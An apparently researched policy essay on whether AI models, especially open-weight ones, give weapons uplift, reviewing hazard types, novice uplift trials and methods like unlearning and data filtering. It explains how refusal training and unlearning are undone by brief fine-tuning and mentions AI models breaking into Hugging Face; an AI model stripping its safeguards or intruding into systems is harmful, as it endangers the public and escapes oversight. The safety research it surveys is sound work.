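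According to the November 2025 essay, both groups of authors also consider alignment unsolved and say that nobody should rely on it as the last or only line of defence. Both want developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to check models during and after training. The *AI 2027* authors accept that AI will be broadly a normal technology until it can do virtually everything the best humans can do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if such a system arrived within a decade, their framework would have failed. The two groups still disagree about how soon that could happen and whether controls outside the model would hold if it did.

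Toner also found, when she pressed advocates of nonproliferation in conversation, that many were at least as worried about AI takeover as about terrorists. They wanted to delay open releases by a year or two, not prevent them permanently. She thinks they would be more convincing if they said so. Despite its alarmed tone, the LessWrong post opposes regulating open models today and calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods.

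### Two questions about scarcity

Comparisons with nuclear weapons often confuse the debate because enriched uranium and plutonium serve two functions that no single resource serves for AI. Nobody can turn a bomb design into a bomb without one of these materials. Their scarcity also limits how many governments or groups can acquire the weapon, and inspectors can count the material.

One question, which concerns the later barriers, is whether someone who has a capability still needs something scarce to cause harm. The answer may differ from one weapon to another. The other question is whether anything scarce limits the spread of the capability itself, which concerns model weights, the chips that train and run them, and the people who know how to build them.

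| | Something scarce limits the spread of the capability | Nothing scarce limits its spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Something scarce stands before the harm** | Governments can guard either point | Governments should guard the scarce thing |
| **Nothing scarce stands before the harm** | Restriction is important and may last | Restriction is important but will not last |

Supporters of restriction rely on the bottom row. They argue that if a person with a capable model needs nothing else scarce to do harm, the harm can only be prevented by acting on the model. Opponents rely on the right-hand column. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in AI Frontiers, argues that AI is less "excludable" than nuclear technology, meaning it is harder to keep people from getting it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue the same way, and add that new digital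 technologies would keep prompting demands for new controls, whereas governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years.

These inferences are compatible. Both are correct in the bottom right corner of the table, where society needs a restriction it cannot maintain.

Toner explains why dangerous capabilities tend to become available to more people. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that wants to slow the most advanced developers can therefore watch a few large data centres, but one that wants to keep a fixed ability from terrorists, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to watch a growing number of people. Toner compares this to a world in which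 a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She proposes instead using the delay before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to build the missing barriers. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen this delay, including keeping the newest models private at first. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly recommended adaptation as a complement to controls on which systems exist and how they spread. They observed that these controls get harder to apply as more developers appear, and that they block good uses along with bad ones.

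Whether adaptation is enough depends on how quickly it happens. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens. She wrote that she didn't "particularly like our chances" if several threats of this kind arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval.

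## Information, know-how and autonomous execution as three different hazards

The case for restricting models starts from the claim that a model has a capability sufficient for grave harm. This may mean that the model holds facts an attacker needs, that it can teach a practical skill, or that it can carry out the attack itself. The difference matters because facts are of little use to an attacker who lacks the skill to apply them, and the attacker does not need that skill if the model can act alone.

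### Information

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or possible spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His definition covers only true information, which matters because models make mistakes. A protocol with a serious error is not an information hazard in his sense, though a novice may not discover the error until the experiment fails.

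Some types on his long list, such as spoilers, have nothing to do with weapons. Of those that do, the most obvious is the data hazard, which lies in specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics. Once the world had seen that a nuclear bomb was possible, a capable state could start working out the details. An attention hazard arises when somebody points to a promising idea, even one that is already public. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, for example, said the group had considered biological weapons because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning how easy they were to make. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews, quotes the remark.

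Attention hazards help explain why a collection of public facts can be dangerous when no single fact is. Bostrom points out that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces a "vast search task" in finding the best one. Suppose a thousand public documents touch on some subject, and three of them, read together, describe a method that works. There are about 166 million possible sets of three. Someone who hands over the right set has revealed no secret but has done nearly all the searching. Real searches are less blind than this because experts know where to look, so the help is most useful to non-experts. A good summary also establishes which of two conflicting sources to trust, what order the steps go in and what is still missing, even if none of the documents contains that information.

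OpenAI described this risk in the safety document it published with GPT-4 in 2023. *El desinterés y la exageración confunden los riesgos reales de las armas* quotes the company as calling the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" a key driver of risk, mainly for people without scientific training. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that information about pathogens is already online therefore doesn't settle how much a model adds, though it does limit the amount. Search engines, review articles and librarians also assemble facts, and a determined person with months to spare can manage without a model.

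That limit disappears when the information is new. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that in August 2026 researchers used models trained on genomes to design thousands of candidate bacteria-killing viruses. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. No library held those designs, but the researchers still needed expert staff and extensive laboratory work to find out which ones were any good.

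### Know-how

Tacit know-how is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain, who said that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal, that the idea had a political purpose. Polanyi feared that governments would take control of science, as he thought Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had done. If the essential knowledge was too personal for a state to possess, only people who had done research could manage science.

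Dennis illustrates the idea with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but other laboratories often could not build one without hiring somebody from Berkeley.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that, contrary to the common view, nuclear weapons could in a qualified sense be uninvented. Textbook physics is explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy without meeting, so it will survive anything short of social catastrophe. Weapons design also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that designers hold and that can be lost when they die. If all design work stopped for perhaps two generations, that skill might vanish, and a country that wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent them.

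Part of the evidence is that physicists badly underestimated the work. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi from the same summer, recounts that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full backing, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original.

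Producing plutonium in a country devastated by the war took up some of those four years, so the delay was not due only to missing skill. Dennis describes a case that better isolates the role of skill. The United States founded a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952, and its designers could read everything that Los Alamos had written down. Their first two nuclear tests still failed, though this may have been because they were trying new designs.

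MacKenzie and Spinardi did not claim that missing know-how makes a bomb impossible. In the version of their study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they concede that newcomers can learn from past programmes how hard the task is, that civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons work preserve some of the skills, and that there may be simpler routes to a crude device. Dennis goes further and calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower". Programmes that lack this knowledge fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but a state with enough time and money can usually succeed, as North Korea did.

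Equipment can also replace skill, so a task can come to require less know-how over the years even without AI. Dennis's example is PCR, a method of copying DNA that once worked only in laboratories where some technician had "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine and learn to operate it.

### What stopped the bioweapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, has made the fullest case that the need for know-how protects the public from biological weapons. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she drew on past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, to argue that gathering the right information and expertise does not guarantee success. Her 2014 book of the same name compared those two programmes with those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

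One of her main examples is a Soviet anthrax weapon that scientists designed in Russia and sent to a plant in Kazakhstan to be produced. As she tells it in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the plant received samples and extensive written instructions but still took five years to produce the weapon. The staff gained the knowledge they lacked only when a team of the original designers came to work beside them. Fitting the process to local conditions took three years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

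In her account, some of this knowledge belongs to teams rather than individuals. A team that has worked together for years can do things that no member could explain or repeat alone, and the ability tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Secrecy makes such knowledge harder to maintain because it keeps colleagues apart. Iraq replaced professional scientists with party loyalists, people in the Soviet programme faked results, and the director of the South African programme used his freedom from supervision to enrich himself.

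The political scientist Jacques Hymans, a reviewer in the roundtable, agrees that a lone terrorist making such a weapon in a basement is a fantasy. But he objects that the book never clearly defines success. Armies wanted weapons with precise and predictable effects that would spare their own troops, whereas someone who only wants many deaths can ignore those requirements. Hymans thinks the anthrax that leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town.

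Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she meant a weapon that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and that an accidental leak is not a weapon. She acknowledges that the American and Soviet programmes succeeded by this definition, though the Soviet one never made weapons from genetically engineered agents. The three programmes that failed were smaller, secret and short of expertise. Her evidence therefore strongly supports the view that know-how is a barrier for terrorist groups and badly run states. It gives less support to the idea that a lack of know-how alone can stop a rich and patient state.

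Two other contributors to the roundtable asked how far the history applies to newer technology. Alexander Montgomery thought the Soviet programme had so many problems that its failures are a poor test of what genetic engineering can do. Lynn Eden asked whether the argument would hold for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that appeared when the book was nearly finished, and which skills the tool would still require, questions that also apply to AI.

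### Execution

With autonomous execution, the model carries out the steps itself, so no person has to learn them. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder whose rungs include expertise, money, materials and access. AI can supply the rungs an attacker is missing or, in some fields, carry out most of the attack on its own, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

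MacKenzie and Spinardi regarded tacit knowledge as a major obstacle to artificial intelligence because nobody could spell it out for a machine. Training on examples partly overcomes this obstacle. No programmer can write down everything that makes a good programmer, but a network can learn much of it from enough code. Once a model has learned a skill, people can copy it along with the weights, so it is not lost when its last practitioner dies. The hope of uninventing a weapon by letting skills disappear therefore does not apply to skills that models have learned. It may still apply to skills that leave little trace in the training data, such as the feel of a delicate manual procedure.

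Copying a model also multiplies skill faster than training people does. According to Dennis, American laboratories took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and had only 50 people at that level even at the height of the Cold War. Once a model has a skill, duplicating it requires only another copy of the file and the chips to run it.

An unreliable skill becomes useful when many copies of a model can attempt the same task. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the true chance would usually be lower. Making that many attempts is also practical only if each failure wastes little time or material. That is often true of software, but a failed laboratory experiment uses up materials and perhaps weeks of work.

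A model can carry out a physical task only if it has access to the necessary equipment and materials. CSIS notes that a model can explain uranium enrichment without supplying a centrifuge or any uranium. Models may gain more of this access in biology, however. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a test of hazardous knowledge in models, cites laboratory automation and outsourcing as reasons to doubt that reagents and equipment will remain hard to obtain.

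### How the three compare

| | Information | Know-how | Autonomous execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker get it without the model? | Usually, given time, unless the model has produced something new | Yes, through years of practice or by recruiting experts | Only by finding skilled people to do the work |
| Does it scale with copies? | Barely: a second copy of a fact adds nothing, though more people may read it | Partly: every learner can have a tutor, but each still has to practise | Yes, as far as the supply of chips allows |
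| Can a refusal or filter on a hosted model reach it? | Yes for an openly dangerous question, less so for a string of harmless ones | With difficulty, since the questions resemble ordinary laboratory troubleshooting | More easily, since the provider can watch the actions as they happen |
| What barrier remains? | Skill, organisation, materials and access | Organisation, materials and access | Whatever the model cannot obtain or get past by itself |

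Two common reassurances cover only part of this table. The first, that the facts are already on the internet, addresses information but not know-how or autonomous execution. The second draws on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history, which shows why information is not enough, but it is little reassurance about a model that does the work itself, except where the work needs human hands.

Autonomous execution is easier to filter and monitor than know-how, so publishing a model's weights removes the most protection against autonomous execution, which is also the hazard with the fewest other barriers.

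### The model as coach

A model that coaches a person step by step falls between know-how and execution. The person does the physical work, describes or films the result, and asks what to do next.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not think AI coaching overcomes the skill barrier. Recent experiments have found critical errors in AI-written protocols and troubleshooting advice, and a user without training in the field cannot spot them. In her view, even flawless instructions are only explicit knowledge and do not give anyone the skill to carry them out or adapt them to a particular laboratory. By this reasoning, coaching helps experts more than novices, because experts can tell good advice from bad.

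*The WMDP Benchmark*, by contrast, counts the ability to troubleshoot experiments as a type of tacit knowledge that written questions can test. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can put some of their tacit knowledge into words, but she attributes this to direct contact as they work and talk side by side. Whether a model watching through a camera comes close enough to such contact is an open question. Her objection is strongest against a fixed set of instructions. A model that sees the result of each step can correct some of its own bad advice, if the mistake appears soon enough and is visible to the camera. In the trials so far, models have helped novices more with writing a protocol than with completing the laboratory work.

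As an AI coach improves, the person it guides contributes less judgement and more manual labour, until the arrangement resembles autonomous execution with a human in place of the robot. It would still not scale like software, because a thousand copies of the coach would need a thousand willing people, each with a bench, supplies and time to practise, and any of them might reveal the work to others.

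## Do models pass on the practical skill that weapons work requires?

Researchers have tested AI coaching on desk tasks, such as answering questions or writing plans, and on carrying out experiments in laboratories. Models have helped novices a great deal with some desk tasks. In the largest laboratory trial published so far, they made no detectable difference to how many novices finished the work, but the trial used models from mid-2025 and was too small to reveal a modest effect.

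The first controlled studies, in 2024, covered only planning and information gathering, and both found little benefit from using a language model. The research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, note that the models dated from summer 2023 and that the plans of the two groups did not differ significantly in viability. OpenAI's study tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Participants with access to GPT-4 gave more accurate answers, by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but these differences were too small to rule out chance.

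### Models against experts

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025) measures the ability to solve practical problems in virology experiments but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question offers several statements, and an answer is correct only if it identifies every true one. Expert virologists, who could use the internet but not AI, averaged about 22%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94% of them, even in their own specialities.

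AI companies now include this test in their safety documents, sometimes in a reduced form. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, leaves out the 172 questions, out of 279, that require images. Troubleshooting often starts with what someone sees in a dish or under a microscope, so a text-only score is a weaker guide to how well a model could coach someone.

Other tests support the same conclusion. The British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models outperformed PhD-level experts in chemistry and biology on open-ended questions, protocol writing and laboratory troubleshooting. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, June 2026) reported that every AI agent tested beat the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots. The agents did best where they could draw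 on published methods and less well where a task needed new reasoning.

### Novices at a computer

A model's own test score doesn't show how much the model helps a person. To measure that help, Zhang and colleagues, mainly from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten people from outside the sciences alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each worked either only with models or only without them. All participants could search the internet, and they had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

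Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those without and 22.2% for the experts, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The study's best-known figure, that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is easy to misread because it is a ratio of odds (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Average accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is between three and four times as high. A critical essay, *Novice Uplift?*, objects that 17% is still a low level of competence and that nobody in the study entered a laboratory. The second objection is stronger, since the strict scoring makes 17% a better result than it looks. Someone guessing at random on a question with four statements would get it right one time in sixteen,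 so the novices without models did about as well as chance, and even experts failed most questions.

Models helped least on a long virology task where researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants without models scored 58% and those with models scored 53%, but the difference was not significant. This suggests that much of the benefit on other tasks came from finding the right source, although problems with the instructions and some refusals by models also affected the virology task. On several other tests, models working alone scored higher than novices using them. The novices evidently failed to get the models' best answers or did not trust those answers.

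Gupta and colleagues at Amazon found less uplift when they asked 527 non-experts to write whole attack plans for a fictional attacker in four weapons domains. Some used only internet search, some used a frontier model before its release, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which had involved the model. An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

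By this rule, the model gave no material uplift in biology, chemistry or nuclear smuggling. It did for radiological weapons, though not in a retest after the developers added safeguards. In chemistry, it improved the operational side of revised plans but not the science. The rule is demanding, so the model could have given a real but smaller benefit without meeting it. The ratings were experts' predictions, since nobody carried out the plans.

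The AI Security Institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus when they had a model as when they had only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute checked the protocols in a laboratory. The effect was larger than for Amazon's complete plans, perhaps because a protocol covers only part of an attack.

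### Novices in the laboratory

Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

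The participants worked on harmless tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff set the goals and provided the equipment but gave no technical instruction. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, compared with four in the AI group (5.2%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6.

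Models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

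The low success rates also limited what the trial could detect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is fair if "large" means something like a tripling.

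The trial was easier than a real weapons project in some ways, because participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process. It was harder in other ways, because they could not ask anyone for help, study at home or continue past eight weeks, all of which a determined person could do.

### Why good answers did not become finished experiments

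Part of the explanation is that the expert who writes a test question has already noticed what went wrong, chosen the relevant details and described them in technical language, while a novice may not notice the problem at all. Even good advice may not help its user much. In Gupta and colleagues' study, experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better for 69% of the model-assisted chemistry plans and 19% of the biology plans, yet found no material uplift in either field.

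Active Site's novices may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at growing cells. Participants with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that seeing someone perform a technique taught them things that written advice did not. During the trial, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them increasingly believed they were missing out.

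Bad advice was the third problem, and perhaps the most important for predicting later results. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the DNA assembly task, where participants had to choose the right materials at a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

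Many of the 56, however, had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Among those 29, the success rate in the practical step was as high as 41%. This figure may be inflated, because they may also have been better at the rest of the work. Still, many participants failed at a step that required no manual skill, after models had often given them wrong information.

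If wrong advice caused many of the trial's failures, a more accurate model could raise the success rate without teaching manual skill. If poor technique had caused nearly all of them, better models would help only by teaching that skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly worded questions better.

### Newer models and more skilled users

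Trials of models from the second half of 2026 are scarce. Reflection's November report on Beam describes a small trial, without laboratory work, that compared Beam with the existing model Kimi K3 and found no material uplift. Laboratory trials were still under way. Because Kimi K3 is also a capable model, the result concerns only marginal risk, the risk Beam adds beyond Kimi K3. The trial could have produced the same result even if both models help a novice far more than the internet does.

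In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* introduced a test of whether coding agents can recreate specialised biology software from limited published information. The test is relevant to restrictions on who can use such software, but it does not measure what a person can do at a laboratory bench.

People with basic university-level biology may gain more from models than complete novices do, partly because they can ask more precise questions, according to the September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Active Site found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much models helped with growing cells, but hardly any of its participants had much experience.

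Some evidence on experts comes from system cards, which companies publish to describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a trial in which 33 PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning task when they used a model and 0.37 when they had only the internet. None of the plans was fully viable. Real cases also suggest that trained users deserve attention. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September, of scientists whose research with Claude could have supported weapons development.

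| Trial | Participants | Models | What it could not detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mainly early to mid-2025 | Whether correct answers lead to working experiments |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | One model, before release | Benefits too small to count as "material"; whether a plan would work |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, eight weeks | Mid-2025 | A modest effect on finishing; progress over a longer period; gains for trained users |
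| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small group | Late 2026 | Laboratory skill; uplift over the internet alone |

### How sceptics and their critics read the results

Sceptics can point out that models' high test scores had led many people to expect a larger effect in the laboratory. Before the Active Site results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. The Active Site result also fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that novices cannot spot errors in the advice they receive.

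After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They thought a later trial in which 25% of novices finished with AI and 5% without it would justify an estimate of 0.7%. They therefore believed that novices' laboratory skill affects the risk, but that a fivefold increase in success would only about double their original estimate.

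The usual reply is that trials lag behind models. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. In a post for the evaluation group METR (2026), one of the trial's leaders notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. The participants' limited skill with AI may also have hidden some of what the models could do.

On its own, this reply could excuse any disappointing result, since there will always be a newer model. Rodriguez and colleagues make it more convincing by identifying specific mistakes that newer models have stopped making. They also predict that future trials will find greater uplift, which a repeat of the trial could disprove. The forecasters were more cautious, and their median prediction was that only 7% of the AI group would finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026.

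Another reply is that these skills were never such a strong barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues argue that people can learn basic laboratory techniques in weeks or months, though expert judgement takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. Active Site's results give them some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. But learning one technique did not mean that people could finish a project, since very few in either group completed the whole sequence.

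Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Many sceptics want evidence of an effect before such precautions are taken, so the same inconclusive trial can be used to support either adding safeguards or waiting.

### A trial that would settle the matter

The most useful next step would be to repeat Active Site's trial with current models and the same harmless tasks. A trial of that size could detect a large effect. If 5% of people finished without AI and 25% with it, about 50 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the standard formula. The same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would require about 435 people in each group, nearly six times as many as in each of Active Site's groups.

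The repeat should include people with a year or two of university biology as well as novices, and give everyone enough practice with the models to use them well. It should also run for longer than eight weeks and require participants to do the work from beginning to end. A third group, coached over video by human experts, would help to show why participants fail. If this group did much better than the AI group, the likely weakness would be the models' advice. If it failed too, the obstacle would probably be something that can't be taught over video.

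A large effect would show that models can pass on enough skill to matter, though an attacker would still have to get past other barriers, such as the screening of DNA orders. A null result would be reassuring only about the models tested and the kinds of people who took part. Measuring how much models help expert teams design something new would require a separate study, which METR expects to be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

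Time is a bigger obstacle to running these trials than cost. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing some of the leading written tests, but it took four people more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for each new model in between. This schedule suits hosted models, whose providers can tighten safeguards after release if a trial reveals a danger, but a trial of an open-weight model would have to finish before release.

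## Can hazardous knowledge be kept out of the weights?

Developers can try to reduce the hazard in a model's weights by training the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, erasing the knowledge from it (unlearning), or leaving the relevant text out of the training data so the model never learns it (data filtering). Any of these can make a model look harmless at release. For an open-weight model, the better test is tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it takes to restore the capability.

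### Refusal training and unlearning

To train refusals, a developer collects dangerous requests, pairs each with a polite refusal, and fine-tunes the model until it also declines requests it has not seen. The knowledge stays in the weights, and the model even needs some of it to recognise dangerous requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities.

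Unlearning targets the knowledge itself. The developer assembles one collection of text for the model to forget and another for it to keep, then trains the model to change its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Circuit breaking makes the activations for hazardous passages unlike the original ones while keeping those for harmless passages the same. A related method, RMU, pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random pattern. Both methods leave the later layers with little usable information, so the model answers hazardous questions badly.

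Further training can quickly reverse this scrambling. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the inventors of such methods often report that the methods withstand thousands of training examples, but when other researchers test them, even the best fail within several hundred steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Methods that resist further training for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

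The most revealing failures follow further training unrelated to the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues trained circuit-broken models on ordinary encyclopedia text, and the hazardous knowledge soon returned. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Concordia AI and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.3), cites research in which as few as ten unrelated examples were enough to restore it. A model cannot learn virology from text about something else, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that models are not organised in a way that lets anyone neatly remove a capability after training.

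### Leaving the material out

Data filtering avoids this problem by removing documents before the model learns from them. O'Brien's team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, built a two-stage filter. The first stage searched every document for words on a list that a language model had compiled from papers on sensitive biology. Documents with two or more of these words went to the second stage, a classifier, which is a small model trained on expert-labelled examples to decide which documents to discard. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. For most of the data, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed words, about 8% of documents.

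They then trained several models from scratch, with and without the filter. They used harmless but related biology questions from the WMDP benchmark as a proxy for weapons knowledge, leaving out those that a model could guess without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test. The models trained with the filter did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering did not noticeably hurt their performance on subjects other than biology.

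Filtered models also resisted further training on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with only the later safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of undoing the filter at less than $100 of computing.

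That price applies only if the attacker already has suitable text, and getting it may be the harder part. The WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are only stand-ins for truly hazardous material. Assembling the real material could take expertise that an attacker lacks, though researchers know little about how much text an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

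The team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to further suppress the models' accurate knowledge. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead, perhaps because even incorrect biology taught them enough vocabulary to guess well.

### Finer filters and larger models

Filtering out whole documents discards the harmless text in them and misses hazardous sentences in documents that look harmless. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads. Their models were too small to show real weapons skills, so they removed medical content as a stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. In the strictest version, they blanked out every token that their classifier labeled as medical.

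The largest token-filtered model learned about as much medicine as an unfiltered model would with 1/7,000 of the computing. Filtering whole documents was less effective, equivalent to using about 1/30 of the computing. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

The 7,000-fold figure measures how little medicine the model had learned, but teaching it medicine afterwards was far easier than the figure suggests. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens of further training as a model that had undergone unlearning, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many.

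Rathi and Radford found that token filtering, which blanks out individual tokens, made a model better at refusing, even though an ignorant model might be expected to miss what it should refuse. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary ones. They think it had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to decide when to refuse. The document-filtered model did worse and also refused many harmless requests.

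In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a form of unlearning during pre-training. They removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. Then, after every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, using some of the removed documents to make medical text harder to predict. In their largest model, this raised the further training needed to match an unfiltered model from 0.10 million tokens of medical text to 2.09 million, a factor of just over 20, compared with a factor of three in their smallest model.

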